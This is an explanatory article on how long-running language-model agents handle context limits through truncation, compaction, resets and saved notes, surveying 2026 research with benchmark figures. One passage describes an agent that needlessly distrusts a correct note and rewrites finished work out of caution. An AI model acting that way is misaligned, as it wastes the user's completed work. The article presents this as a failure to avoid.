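# Long-running language-model agents working across context resets, compaction and external notes

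## Why a long task outruns an agent's context

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing a file, searching the web or pressing a button in a game. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a task that lasts hours or weeks produces far more than that. The program therefore repeatedly shortens or discards the record of earlier work, and the agent continues from a summary, its saved notes and the current state of whatever it was working on. Coding agents on large projects work this way, as did the Claude and Gemini models that played Pokémon games in public.

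Suppose an agent is writing a program that turns bank statements into a monthly household budget. Three hours in, the program running the agent clears its history and restarts it. The agent now has its instructions, the user's request and a short notes file that reads "Parser for the third bank finished, all tests pass. Next: monthly totals." (The parser is the part that reads a bank's particular layout.) The same model wrote those lines an hour ago, but its context contains no record of writing them or of anything else from the three hours. It should spend a minute running the tests before it starts on the monthly totals, because the note is out of date. After writing it, the agent changed how the parser reads dates and broke one of the tests.

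### What the model sees at each call

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and nothing the agent does during those three hours changes them. The weights supply the model's general knowledge of programming, but its information about this program, with its three banks and its broken test, can come only from the text it receives.

A call is one run of a language model, in which it takes in text and produces a reply. The model itself retains nothing between calls, so it must receive the text it needs each time. This text is the context. Developers measure its length in tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can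 take in at one call.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the context window has to fit the instructions, every earlier message, all tool results, images and documents, and the descriptions of the available tools. It also has to fit the reply the model is writing and any reasoning it produces before answering. Developers can cache the repeated part of a context to make it cheaper to process, but the cached tokens still take up as much room.

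The model's own earlier reasoning may also be missing from its context. For older Claude models, Anthropic's interface removes the reasoning from previous turns of a conversation, so the context could show that the model picked one date library over another but not why. For newer models (Opus from version 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6), the interface keeps the reasoning by default, and it takes up space like any other text.

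Anthropic likens the context window to working memory, and Google's *Long context* compares it to short-term memory. The comparison is fair about size but misleading about retention, because some of what passes through a person's short-term memory enters long-term memory without deliberate effort, and nothing in a context does. If the agent discovers that the third bank writes the day before the month, it loses that fact when the text containing it leaves the context, unless it has written the fact down somewhere else.

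### The loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It builds the context, runs the tools and decides what the model sees next. A model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, a study of how to shorten agents' histories without harming their work, describe the usual cycle: the model reasons over the accumulated conversation, issues a tool call and observes the result, and each step goes back into the context. In outline:

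```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task + saved notes
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    append reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    result = run the tool call
    append result to context
    if context is too long: context = shorten(context)
```

Only the variable `context` carries information to the model from one pass through the loop to the next. In the budget example, if the model requests a test run and the harness appends sixty lines of output, the next call contains those sixty lines and everything before them. Without the last line of the loop, the work would end at the context limit. Anthropic's interface rejects any request whose input exceeds the window, and on recent models a reply that reaches the limit partway through stops there.

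Shortening an agent's context can mean truncation, compaction or a reset. Truncation drops earlier history without replacing it; some chat interfaces do this on a rolling basis, oldest messages first. Compaction replaces earlier history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary, and the agent continues from that as though it were the history. In a reset, the agent starts again with an empty context, and the harness adds the instructions and whatever saved material it has been set up to supply.

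That material may include notes, which are any text the agent has stored outside its context to read later. It may also include a handoff, a document that one session leaves for the next to explain where the work stands. An agent writes a handoff for a known reader and at a natural moment, but it can write ordinary notes at any point, including before it knows how things will turn out.

As Chen and colleagues point out, all of these operations shorten the history by predicting what the agent will need later, and working out what to do later is the agent's own job.

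### Where progress is kept

After three hours, the agent's progress on the budget program is spread across its context, its notes and the environment state (the lasting effects of past work on the world). A reset affects each of these differently.

The context holds the most information, including the output of every test and a record of the two date libraries that the agent tried and gave up on. It also holds the user's answer, given an hour in when the agent asked about refunds, that they count as negative spending, not income. A reset removes all of this except what the agent has copied elsewhere or the harness puts back.

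Notes survive a context reset word for word, which makes them useful but also preserves statements that are no longer true. An agent might write "All tests pass" and then break a test by editing the parser a few minutes later, and nothing in the note would show the change. Notes also contain only what the agent thought was worth recording at the time. It might leave out a rule about refunds because the rule seems minor and it expects to deal with it soon.

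The environment state here consists of the source files, the tests, the installed libraries and any budget tables the program has already produced. It survives the reset and, unlike the notes, it is current, so the broken test will fail for anyone who runs it. But it records outcomes and very little about reasons or intentions. The agent can see from the code that the parser uses a particular library, but not that two others failed. It also cannot recover the user's answer about refunds from the code, because it had not yet written the part that handles them. Checking the environment also uses resources, since each file the agent opens takes a call and fills part of the new context.

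When the notes and the environment disagree about whether the tests pass, the agent can find out within a minute by running them. But the refund rule is in neither the notes nor the environment, so there is no disagreement to alert the agent that it is missing.

### How far a million tokens goes

The obvious remedy is a larger context window, and windows have grown. According to Google, early generative models could process 8,000 tokens at a time, and later ones 32,000 or 128,000. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Understanding the context window*, put the capacity at 200,000.

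By late 2026, the large developers' recent models had context windows of about one million tokens. Anthropic gives one million for its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Neon's input and output combined. Output includes the model's reasoning and tool calls, so these also reduce the room left for input.

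Google estimates that a million tokens is about 50,000 lines of code, or eight English novels of average length. The finished budget program would fit many times over, but the record of making it may not, because that record contains every file the agent opened, often in several versions, and the output of every test.

Anthropic told developers in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that they no longer needed lossy summaries or context clearing, since the full conversation stays intact. It quoted a user whose coding agent could use more than 100,000 tokens searching logs, databases and source code before compaction set in and details disappeared. The claim seems right for a job of that size, but ten such searches would fill the 1M-token window too, and Anthropic's documentation still recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running conversations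 and agents.

If each pass through the loop adds 2,000 tokens and takes twenty seconds (both figures are illustrative, and real agents vary widely), a window of one million tokens is full after 500 passes, or a little under three hours. A week of continuous work at that pace produces about 60 million tokens, enough to fill the window sixty times. Doubling the window would halve the number of times the harness has to shorten the history, but the agent would still depend on summaries and notes for most of the week. Longer replies also reduce the number of sessions a task needs, but a long enough task still has to be divided. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, reports that Google raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to one million with Gemini 4 Argon so that the model could work in fewer sessions.

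Cost gives developers a reason to shorten the history before they have to. The harness sends the whole context at every call, so the total text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of passes. If each pass adds s tokens, the model reads about s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n passes. At 2,000 tokens per pass, 450 passes in a single growing context come to 203 million tokens. If the harness resets the agent every 50 passes, the total is 23 million, plus whatever the handoffs add. OpenAI charges one dollar per million tokens of cached input for GPT-6 Astra, and double that once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. At those prices, rereading costs about 390 dollars with the single long context and about 23 dollars with the nine short ones.

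Models also tend to perform worse as their context grows, even before the window is full, a decline known as context rot. Google says accuracy is around 99 percent when a model looks for a single fact in a long text, but warns that it is lower when the model needs several facts, as an agent returning to a half-finished program nearly always does.

Finally, some breaks in an agent's work have nothing to do with length, so a larger context window would not prevent them. The computer may crash, the user may close the session and open a new one the next morning, or the harness may give part of the job to a second agent, which returns only a short result to the first.

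### What goes wrong afterwards

Lost progress is one of four failures that recur when agents work across such breaks. The agent that no longer has the refund rule will finish the monthly totals, count refunds as income and report success, with no error message. Chen and colleagues give a real case, in which a web-browsing agent had to find a first name that fitted a set of clues. It had three candidates and had partly verified the correct one, Tom, but the summary listed only the other two as awaiting verification. The agent investigated those and never came back to Tom.

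Repeated work is often less harmful, because the final result may still be right. Without a record of the two failed date libraries, the agent may reinstall the first and spend another forty minutes finding out why it does not work. The problem becomes serious when each session ends before the agent has written down that an approach failed, because the agent is then likely to start the next session with the same approach.

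For practical purposes, an agent believes a note when it acts as though the note were true. In the opening example, if the agent believes the false note "all tests pass" and builds the monthly totals on top of the broken parser, the error spreads into new code. The agent may then write another note saying that the totals are done, leaving the next session with two notes that are consistent but wrong.

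When an agent needlessly distrusts a correct note, the mistake is easier to overlook because it looks like caution. Suppose the parser really was finished, but the agent cannot recall finishing it. To be safe, it rereads all the source files and rewrites the parser. This throws away the work the note was supposed to protect and may introduce new faults.

An instruction that reduces one of these last two failures can easily increase the other. An agent told to verify everything in its notes would have caught the broken test, but it would also have rechecked dozens of correct statements after every reset. A sensible agent would weigh the time a check takes against the harm an error would do. That is easy for the parser, whose tests take a minute to run. If the agent had written down the refund rule, a later session could not have checked it against the files, and would have had to trust the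 note or ask the user again.

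## How the context is shortened or cleared

The last line of the agent loop shortens the context when it grows too long, usually by compaction. In the budget example, the harness might compact the history while the agent is repairing the parser for the third bank. Whether the agent later handles refunds correctly then depends on what the model puts in the summary.

### One compaction, step by step

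Suppose an agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens, and its harness compacts the history once it reaches 160,000. The harness counts the tokens in the history before each call. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, writes the test as τ(H) ≥ ρW, where τ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, W is the size of the window and ρ is the trigger ratio, 0.8 in this example.

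Once the history passes the limit, the harness adds an instruction to summarize it. The history, the instruction and the summary must all fit in the window. *FrogNano* reserves a fifth of the window for the summary, so in a 200,000-token window, a 1,000-token instruction would leave 200,000 − 1,000 − 40,000 = 159,000 tokens for the history. If the history is longer than that, the harness drops the oldest steps, always removing a tool call together with its result. With a limit of 160,000 tokens, the model would therefore write the summary without seeing the first step or two.

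The model then writes the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collects 29 summary prompts from the repositories of widely used agents. With 21 of them, the model has to give decisions or next steps as well as a record of what has happened, so it is also planning when it summarizes.

Next, the harness builds the new context by putting back the standing instructions and the user's original request word for word and adding the summary. Harnesses differ in how many of the most recent steps they keep. *FrogNano* discards them all, whereas *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the last two by default and *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps one in its experiments. When recent steps are kept, an agent that was about to fix an error still has the exact error message rather than a paraphrase.

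Finally, the agent takes its next action. If the summary reads "Banks one and two done. Third bank writes the day before the month; fix under way. Next: rerun the tests", the agent will probably rerun the tests. The summary omits the user's mention of refunds, so the agent won't take it into account.

Compaction can be written as M = C(H; r), where H is the history, C is the compactor (usually the same model with a different instruction), r is the share of tokens retained and M is the summary. For example, if a 14,000-token summary replaces 144,000 tokens of history, r is about 0.1. The context after compaction might then total 30,000 tokens, made up of the summary, 12,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and 4,000 tokens for the last two steps.

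The agent now has 130,000 tokens to fill before the next compaction. At 2,000 tokens per action, that is 65 actions, so a task of 10,000 actions needs about 154 compactions. A fuller summary would lose less each time, but the next compaction would come sooner. If compaction left 60,000 tokens in the context instead of 30,000, each cycle would hold 50 actions and the task would need 200 compactions.

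Each history after the first begins with the previous summary, so later summaries are partly summaries of summaries. Many harnesses store the whole transcript and could avoid this by summarizing it afresh each time. But *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Deployed agents therefore build on the previous summary. If the agent has neither used the refund rule nor saved it in a note, the rule has to survive each of those 154 compactions.

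### What coding agents do

Tirmazi and colleagues examined OpenAI's Codex, whose source code is public, and compared it with other agents. Codex has a token threshold for each model that is below the model's context window. When a session crosses this threshold, Codex sends the model the entire history with a fixed prompt and replaces the history with the resulting summary. It then shows a warning that the model may become less accurate in long sessions with repeated compaction.

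Google's Gemini CLI also relies on summaries. It compacts the context when it fills a certain percentage of the window, which the user can change, and the summary follows a fixed format with labelled fields. Anthropic's Claude Code uses methods that need less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, before it generates a summary. OpenCode, an open-source agent, can delete the results of old tool calls as a separate step. Deleting old results is often a sensible place to start, because a file listing from two hours ago takes up a lot of room and the agent can produce it again.

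Some tools shorten the context without summarizing it. OpenAI's Assistants interface can keep only the most recent messages or drop messages from the middle of a conversation. Aider, a coding tool, ranks the functions and other named parts of a project by importance and gives the model as many as will fit.

### Context rot

Context rot is the reason for a harness to compact before the window is full. Without it, compacting as late as possible would be best. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew, even though the model still had all the information it needed. That range is too wide to be much help in predicting the loss for a particular model or task.

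Another problem with an agent's history is that it contains the agent's own mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, say that flawed early reasoning and search results the agent has moved past continue to influence what it writes. In their tests with web-search agents, deleting the whole history whenever it reached 30 percent of the window gave better results than keeping everything, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points across all three models. This is only weak evidence of context rot, because the runs that kept everything had to stop when the window was full, and some of the difference may come from having more room to work.

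*CompactionRL* provides a cleaner comparison, testing one model, GLM-4.5-Air, with either a 160,000-token window and no compaction or an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the model solved 59.5 percent without compaction and 59.8 percent with it. In *RECAP*, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, did worse with compaction because it lost more from summarizing than it gained from a shorter context. Its score fell from 49.8 to 45.8 percent on the same benchmark when it had to work in 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000, and from 49.2 to 40.7 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions.

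Developers nevertheless often compact early. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. Even the highest figure is a tenth of the context window of Anthropic's recent models.

### Choosing the moment

Compacting only when the window is nearly full keeps the agent's old mistakes in context longer than necessary. Compacting at fixed intervals, after a set number of tokens or steps, clears them sooner but can interrupt the agent at a bad moment. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to combine four facts to reach the answer "Medusa mushroom". After it had verified the facts, a scheduled compaction removed them, and the agent guessed "Morel mushroom" instead.

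SelfCompact lets the model choose when to compress its context. At regular intervals, the harness adds a short set of criteria to the end of the context and asks the model whether to compress or continue. Under these criteria, the model should compress when it has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, and continue when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must support its decision with quotations from its own history. If it decides to continue, the harness removes the question and reply before work resumes. The check takes little compute because the harness can reuse the cached processing of everything before the question.

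The researchers tried this on three sets of search questions, using 150 questions from each. The table gives the average accuracy and the cost per question.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6%, $0.13 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 48.9%, $0.25 |
| Delete everything at 30% of the window | 38.2%, $0.03 | 57.5%, $0.04 | 52.1%, $0.09 |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2%, $0.04 | 59.6%, $0.06 | 55.4%, $0.10 |
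| Summarize at 30% of the window | 41.5%, $0.05 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 54.7%, $0.14 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4%, $0.07 | 63.9%, $0.08 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

SelfCompact was 4.5 to 4.9 points more accurate than summarizing at a fixed threshold. It cost about half as much as running without compaction, but more than the fixed threshold for two of the three models. Keeping only the last three turns did about as well as a scheduled summary, so on these tasks a badly timed summary seems to be little better than no summary.

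On competition mathematics, SelfCompact's largest reported gain over no compaction was 18.1 points, from 34.2 to 52.3 percent, with the model Qwen3.5-9B. This overstates the method's benefit, because the model used about 93,000 tokens per question with SelfCompact and 16,000 without compaction. Summaries at fixed intervals, with a nearly equal budget of 90,000 tokens, already raised the score to 44.9 percent, so better timing accounts for roughly seven of the 18 points.

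The models were poor at choosing when to compact without guidance. When the researchers removed the criteria and let GLM-4.7-Flash decide when to compact, its average score fell from 46.4 to 41.0 percent, slightly below its score with a fixed threshold. A small Qwen model showed the same pattern in mathematics. The researchers tested only open-weight models and acknowledge that stronger systems may recognize a cluttered context without being told what to look for.

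With the small Qwen model, scheduled summaries turned a wrong answer into a right one 1,486 times and a right answer into a wrong one 1,009 times. Skipping every summary at which the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4 to 52.9 percent. This is an upper limit on what this kind of better timing could achieve, since a real harness has no answer key. SelfCompact reached only 45.5 percent.

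### Removing old steps without a summary

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) avoid summaries by having the agent label its work as it goes. The agent marks each stretch of work as exploration, such as searching and reading files, or as action, such as editing them. When it begins an action, it lists the explorations the action depends on. If the context exceeds its budget, a fixed procedure removes material without calling a model.

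The procedure starts with the oldest finished action, because its effects should already be in the files. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that depended on it. Within an exploration, it removes the model's reasoning first, then bulky search results, then smaller tool outputs, and the whole exploration only if necessary. Actions go through the same stages, except that their reasoning is not removed separately. When the agent finishes an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned, which stays after the rest is removed. The procedure never deletes anything the user wrote.

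In the budget example, this procedure would protect the refund rule because it came from the user. But if the agent labelled its attempts with the two failed date libraries as actions, the procedure would remove them early, on the assumption that the files preserve the result. The files would contain nothing from attempts the agent had undone. The method also depends on accurate labels, and frequent removals can mean more computation because each one invalidates the cache for the context after it.

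Semenov and Dorofeev report that one session completed 89 tasks in a row over 80 million tokens, as accurately as separate sessions for each task. This suggests that the accumulated history did not reduce accuracy. But if separate sessions did equally well, the tasks cannot have required much memory of earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence that the agent retained the information a single long project would need.

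### Checking a summary before using it

Slipstream, the system by Chen and colleagues, shortens the context with a summary but tests the summary before the agent uses it. The agent continues working with the full history while a separate call to the model writes the summary. The agent usually takes another two to four steps before the summary is ready, and those steps show what information it needed. A judge, by default the same model, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and whether it would lead to the same plan. If the judge finds a problem, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

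Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary compaction using two open-weight models. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 8.8 points, and tasks took 11 to 40 percent less time because the agent no longer had to wait. Running the two processes in parallel without a judge saved most of that time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came mainly from the judge's checks. The judge rejected fewer than one summary in ten. Much smaller models were nearly as good at judging.

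Slipstream's check can catch only errors that matter within a few steps, so it would not notice if compaction dropped a refund rule that the agent didn't need until the next day. In the coding tests, 88 percent of the compaction errors that affected the agent's behaviour first showed up within three steps, but those runs were short. The researchers set the default trigger at about a fifth of the average run, which for one model was 6,000 tokens, so a typical coding run with that model was only about 30,000 tokens long.

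Summaries can also add material that has no source. Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries written with the prompt of OpenClaw, a widely used agent, during tasks in simulated everyday apps. A separate model judged whether each entry had a source in the tool results or the previous summary. It found no source for 67.7 percent of the entries listing work still to do, compared with 3.4 percent of those recording names, numbers and other exact identifiers. These figures are upper bounds because the judge tended to err towards finding no source.

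Such entries can lead the agent to take wrong actions. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen examined, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary, and the tool results supported only four of those entries.

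The proposed remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes every entry that scores below a threshold and leaves the others unchanged. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 on two benchmarks, it improved the rate at which the agent solved a task in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percent in every combination of model and benchmark. On the app tasks, however, GPT-5.6 Luna had solved 64.3 percent of tasks in all three attempts with ordinary summaries and 78.6 percent with its full history, so a gain of at most 8.9 percent cannot have closed the gap.

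Pruning also cannot restore anything the summary left out. In the budget example, the source test would need to count the user's messages as a source. The user's answer about refunds came partway through the work and is not a tool result, so the harness might otherwise delete it, and it is the only entry that no file could replace.

### Training a model to summarize

Another approach is to make the model better at writing summaries. *CompactionRL* first kept the same coding model and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. Depending on the summarizer, the coding model fixed between 49.0 and 55.5 percent of bugs, a difference of 6.5 points.

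They then trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and has its weights adjusted to make successful outputs more likely. The reward depends on whether the agent solved the task, and it applies to both the agent's actions and the summaries it wrote along the way. The researchers did not score summaries separately because they doubted that a hand-made measure would capture which details matter later. They reduced the credit for earlier actions and summaries according to how much text the agent produced afterwards, so a summary from the start of a long run receives less credit than one written just before the end.

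This training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score with compaction from 59.8 to 66.4 percent on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and from 21.3 to 26.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash gained 5.5 and 6.7 points. Some of the gain came from practice at continuing from summaries, since the models improved on the coding tasks even when the researchers excluded the summaries from training. Including the summaries added another 1.5 to 7.8 points.

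Training without compaction could even make an agent perform worse with it. GLM-4.7-Flash fixed 50.5 percent of the bugs with compaction before any training, but only 48.2 percent after training on uninterrupted histories. A developer who trains an agent in one long context and then deploys it with compaction may lose part of what the training achieved.

*RECAP* adds a more direct reward for the summary. A good summary, on this view, should leave the agent behaving as it would have with its full history. The training objective is

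```
task success − λ × D
```

where D measures how far the model's behaviour after compaction departs from what the same model would do with the full history, and λ sets how much this counts. For every token the agent writes after a compaction, the method compares the probabilities the model assigns with the summary in its context and with the original history there instead. It adds up the differences using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The summary earns a higher reward when D is small, and the agent also learns to act more as it would have with the full history.

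With a 32,000-token window, Jiang and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 58.2 to 62.8 percent on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8 to 51.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The lower scores are for a model already trained with compaction on task success alone, so the gains of 4.6 and 4.3 points are in addition to any from that training. The BrowseComp-Plus result is less certain because it is based on 150 questions and varied by about four points between evaluation runs.

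Rewarding the summary alone lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus by 1.5 points and raised the score on the other benchmark by 1.1 points. Most of the improvement came only when the agent also learned to act on the summary.

The method assumes that the model behaves well with its full history, which is probably reasonable at 32,000 tokens. In a much longer context, where context rot has degraded the model's behaviour, the training would teach the agent to reproduce the behaviour that compaction is meant to prevent.

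### How short a summary can be

Better training cannot remove every loss from compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the length of a summary by modeling compaction as a two-person problem. Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob a single message, which represents the summary. Bob must then use only that message to answer a question Alice did not know in advance. The length of the shortest message that keeps his error rate below a chosen level is the problem's one-way communication complexity.

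They prove that the smallest possible summary has exactly this length. The proof is short because the two situations are the same, with the compactor as Alice and the model that later reads the summary as Bob. The result is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question.

Suppose a project uses 500 of about a million existing software packages, and the user may later ask whether any of them is on a list of insecure packages. That list could name any package, so the summary has to identify all 500 exactly. This takes at least 500 × log₂(1,048,576/500), or about 5,500 bits, which is a little over half the 10,000 bits needed to write them as plain 20-bit codes. No one-sentence summary can hold enough information for the agent to answer every such question correctly.

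The theorem assumes that the compactor finishes the summary before the question arrives, and that the question does not depend on what the summary contains. It covers a single compaction, although repeated compaction can only lose more information. The minimum it gives for the summary's size accounts only for how much information the summary must hold, so a language model may need far more space to use that information.

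An experiment by the same researchers suggests that the gap can be large. They gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a particular item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits designed for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space. This is a hard test for a prose summary, and it is an open question whether a language model could reliably read such a table.

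The researchers also show that keeping a selection of the original items can take more space than writing something new. To record which of 1,024 possible items occurred, a compactor can write one bit for each, or 1,024 bits. Eviction, which can only keep or delete the original items, needs up to 10,240 bits. Eviction is more faithful, though, because a summary may contain things that never happened.

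All of these limits apply to an agent that has only its summary. The agent that needs the list of packages can usually open the project file that names them, so its summary only has to include where to look. The refund rule isn't recorded anywhere else, so the summary has to include the rule itself.

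## What a summary loses or distorts

The budget agent may count refunds as income because its summary dropped the user's rule, but it could also make that mistake with the rule in front of it. To measure what compaction costs, researchers have to keep the agent and the task the same and change only the summary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, did this with 200 tasks and twelve summarizing models. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built Slipstream.)

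### One agent, twelve summarizers

The tasks are 79 research questions from BrowseComp, which take many web searches to answer, 96 software bugs from SWE-bench, and 25 office jobs involving files and tools. For each task, the researchers took a successful run and cut it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The model being tested then reduced the history before the cut to about a tenth of its length. The task and the standing instructions stayed in the context word for word.

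A fixed agent continued from the summary, with the environment as it was at the cut. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 for research and coding, and GPT-5.5 Codex for the office jobs. It could take only as many actions as the original run had taken after the cut. If the original run took 30 actions and the cut came after the 22nd, the agent could take at most eight.

Averaged over the twelve summarizers, the agent completed 56.7 percent of the tasks. It completed 68.5 percent with the best summaries, from Claude Opus 5, and 46.0 percent with the worst, from Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. Only the summarizer differed, so this choice changed the completion rate by up to 22.5 percentage points. The average was 74 percent for coding tasks, 43 percent for research questions and 32 percent for office jobs, although the last figure is rough because there were only 25 office jobs.

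The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Sol list what an agent would need to know each time its context was cut, about 28 items per task, and compare every summary with the list. The summaries took up a tenth of the space of the text they replaced. They preserved 69.1 percent of the items, left out 25.3 percent and distorted 5.6 percent. One missing item can be enough to stop a task.

### What the environment keeps

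Research tasks became harder the later the cut came, while coding tasks became easier. To find out why, the researchers reran the tasks without the history or a summary. The coding agent had only the task and the project files, either as they were at the cut or in their original state. The research agent had only the question, because its earlier searches hadn't changed anything on the web. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

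| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: question only | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Research: question and summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding: original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: files at the cut, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: files at the cut and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

By the last cut, the coding agent had usually written part of the solution into the files, and 88 percent of the runs contained an edit, compared with 30 percent at the first cut. An agent with no record of the earlier work could therefore solve 71.9 percent of the bugs starting from the part-finished files, but only 15.6 percent starting from the original files.

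The summary made no real difference to coding at the first cut, where the 2.7-point deficit was less than one task out of 33. It added about 14 points at the later cuts, probably by supplying reasons and plans that weren't recorded in the files. On one bug in SymPy, an algebra library, the agent had found the function it needed but had not yet edited anything. Four of the twelve summaries left that function out, and the agent failed with all four. In one of those runs, it spent half of its eight remaining actions finding and rereading code it had already found.

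For research tasks, the falling scores are not good evidence that summaries get worse as a search gets longer. The summary added 26 or 27 points at every cut. The score without it fell from 26.9 to 7.4 percent because the agent had fewer actions left in which to redo the search, and this seems to explain most of the decline. The researchers instead attribute the decline to the summary having more to carry as the search goes on, since the evidence exists only in the history. The loss is still real, because a perfect summary would have made up for having fewer actions left.

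*CompAct-Bench* counters that, among research tasks cut at the same stage, those with more actions remaining were not significantly more likely to succeed. This is a fairly weak test because tasks with many actions left are also the ones that took the original agent longest, and those are probably harder.

### Missing facts and altered ones

The researchers then checked the summaries used in the failed runs for errors and examined what the agent did afterwards. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the summaries and the agent's later behaviour separately, without seeing one while labelling the other. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

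When a summary lacked an important fact, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already finished. It was 13.8 points more likely to do so when the summary misreported what it had done or still had to do. In 95 percent of the failed runs where information was missing, the agent tried to reconstruct it, so it often spent its remaining actions recovering its earlier progress.

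Distorted summaries were associated with a different mistake, acting on an unconfirmed idea as if it were established. This mistake was 10.5 points more common when the summary had changed or lost a goal or constraint, and 7.3 points more common when it contradicted facts in the history.

One research question was about a school that was founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' and a boys' school and took a Latin name. In its last action before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name. The original agent did not accept it and kept searching. One summarizer left nothing out but presented this possible answer as settled, putting Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent submitted the wrong answer two actions later.

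A summary can also leave open a question that the agent had already settled. Another question was about a medical article with seven authors and 63 excluded patients. The agent had found an article with 63 exclusions, noticed that it had eight authors, and decided to look elsewhere. All twelve summaries recorded the eight authors, so a count of surviving facts would have given them the same score. Three also recorded that the agent had ruled the article out and one merely noted the mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight left the matter open, and with five of those the agent used up all 39 remaining actions.

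The evidence is stronger for repeated work than for acting on unverified ideas. The difference was only 5.2 points for the error label that covers summaries presenting an open hypothesis as settled, though such summaries should be the clearest cause of acting on unverified ideas. Factual errors went with repeated work (7.4 points) about as often as with acting on unverified ideas.

All of these differences are associations, and they come only from failed runs. *CompAct-Bench* found at least one summary error in 86 percent of the runs that used up their actions and 93 percent of the other failures, but it gives no comparable figure for successful runs. If most successful runs also had a summary error, those percentages would do little to explain why agents fail. A confusing task could also cause both a poor summary and repeated work, without either causing the other.

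Compaction sometimes helped. In the longest research task, the agent had about 700,000 characters of history before the cut and no candidate answer. While summarizing that history, GPT-5.6-Sol identified two search results that the agent had never followed up, one of which was the article it needed. The agent then finished in three more actions, compared with 49 in the original run. This case is exceptional, but it shows that a summarizer that rereads the whole history can find things the agent missed.

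### A missing comparison

The agent had solved all 200 tasks before compaction and solved 56.7 percent after it, but compaction almost certainly caused less than the full 43-point drop. The researchers kept a task only if the agent solved it three times out of three, and a task that it solves 80 percent of the time passes that test about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). If all the tasks were like that, the agent would solve only 80 percent of them on another attempt with its full history, and compaction would account for about 23 points.

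The limit on actions probably inflates the loss further. The limit is based on a single successful run, and another run could easily need one or two more actions even without compaction. One research task allowed only three actions. In each domain, more than 91 percent of failures came from running out of actions, and the successful office runs used a median of 93 percent of their limit.

*CompAct-Bench* does not report a direct control, in which the agent restarts at the cut with its full history and the same limit. The runs without any history therefore give a lower bound for comparison, but there is no upper bound. *CompAct-Bench* also cuts each run at only one point, so the three columns in the table describe different tasks, matched for length. Neither limitation affects the differences between summarizers, which were all tested on the same tasks with the same limits.

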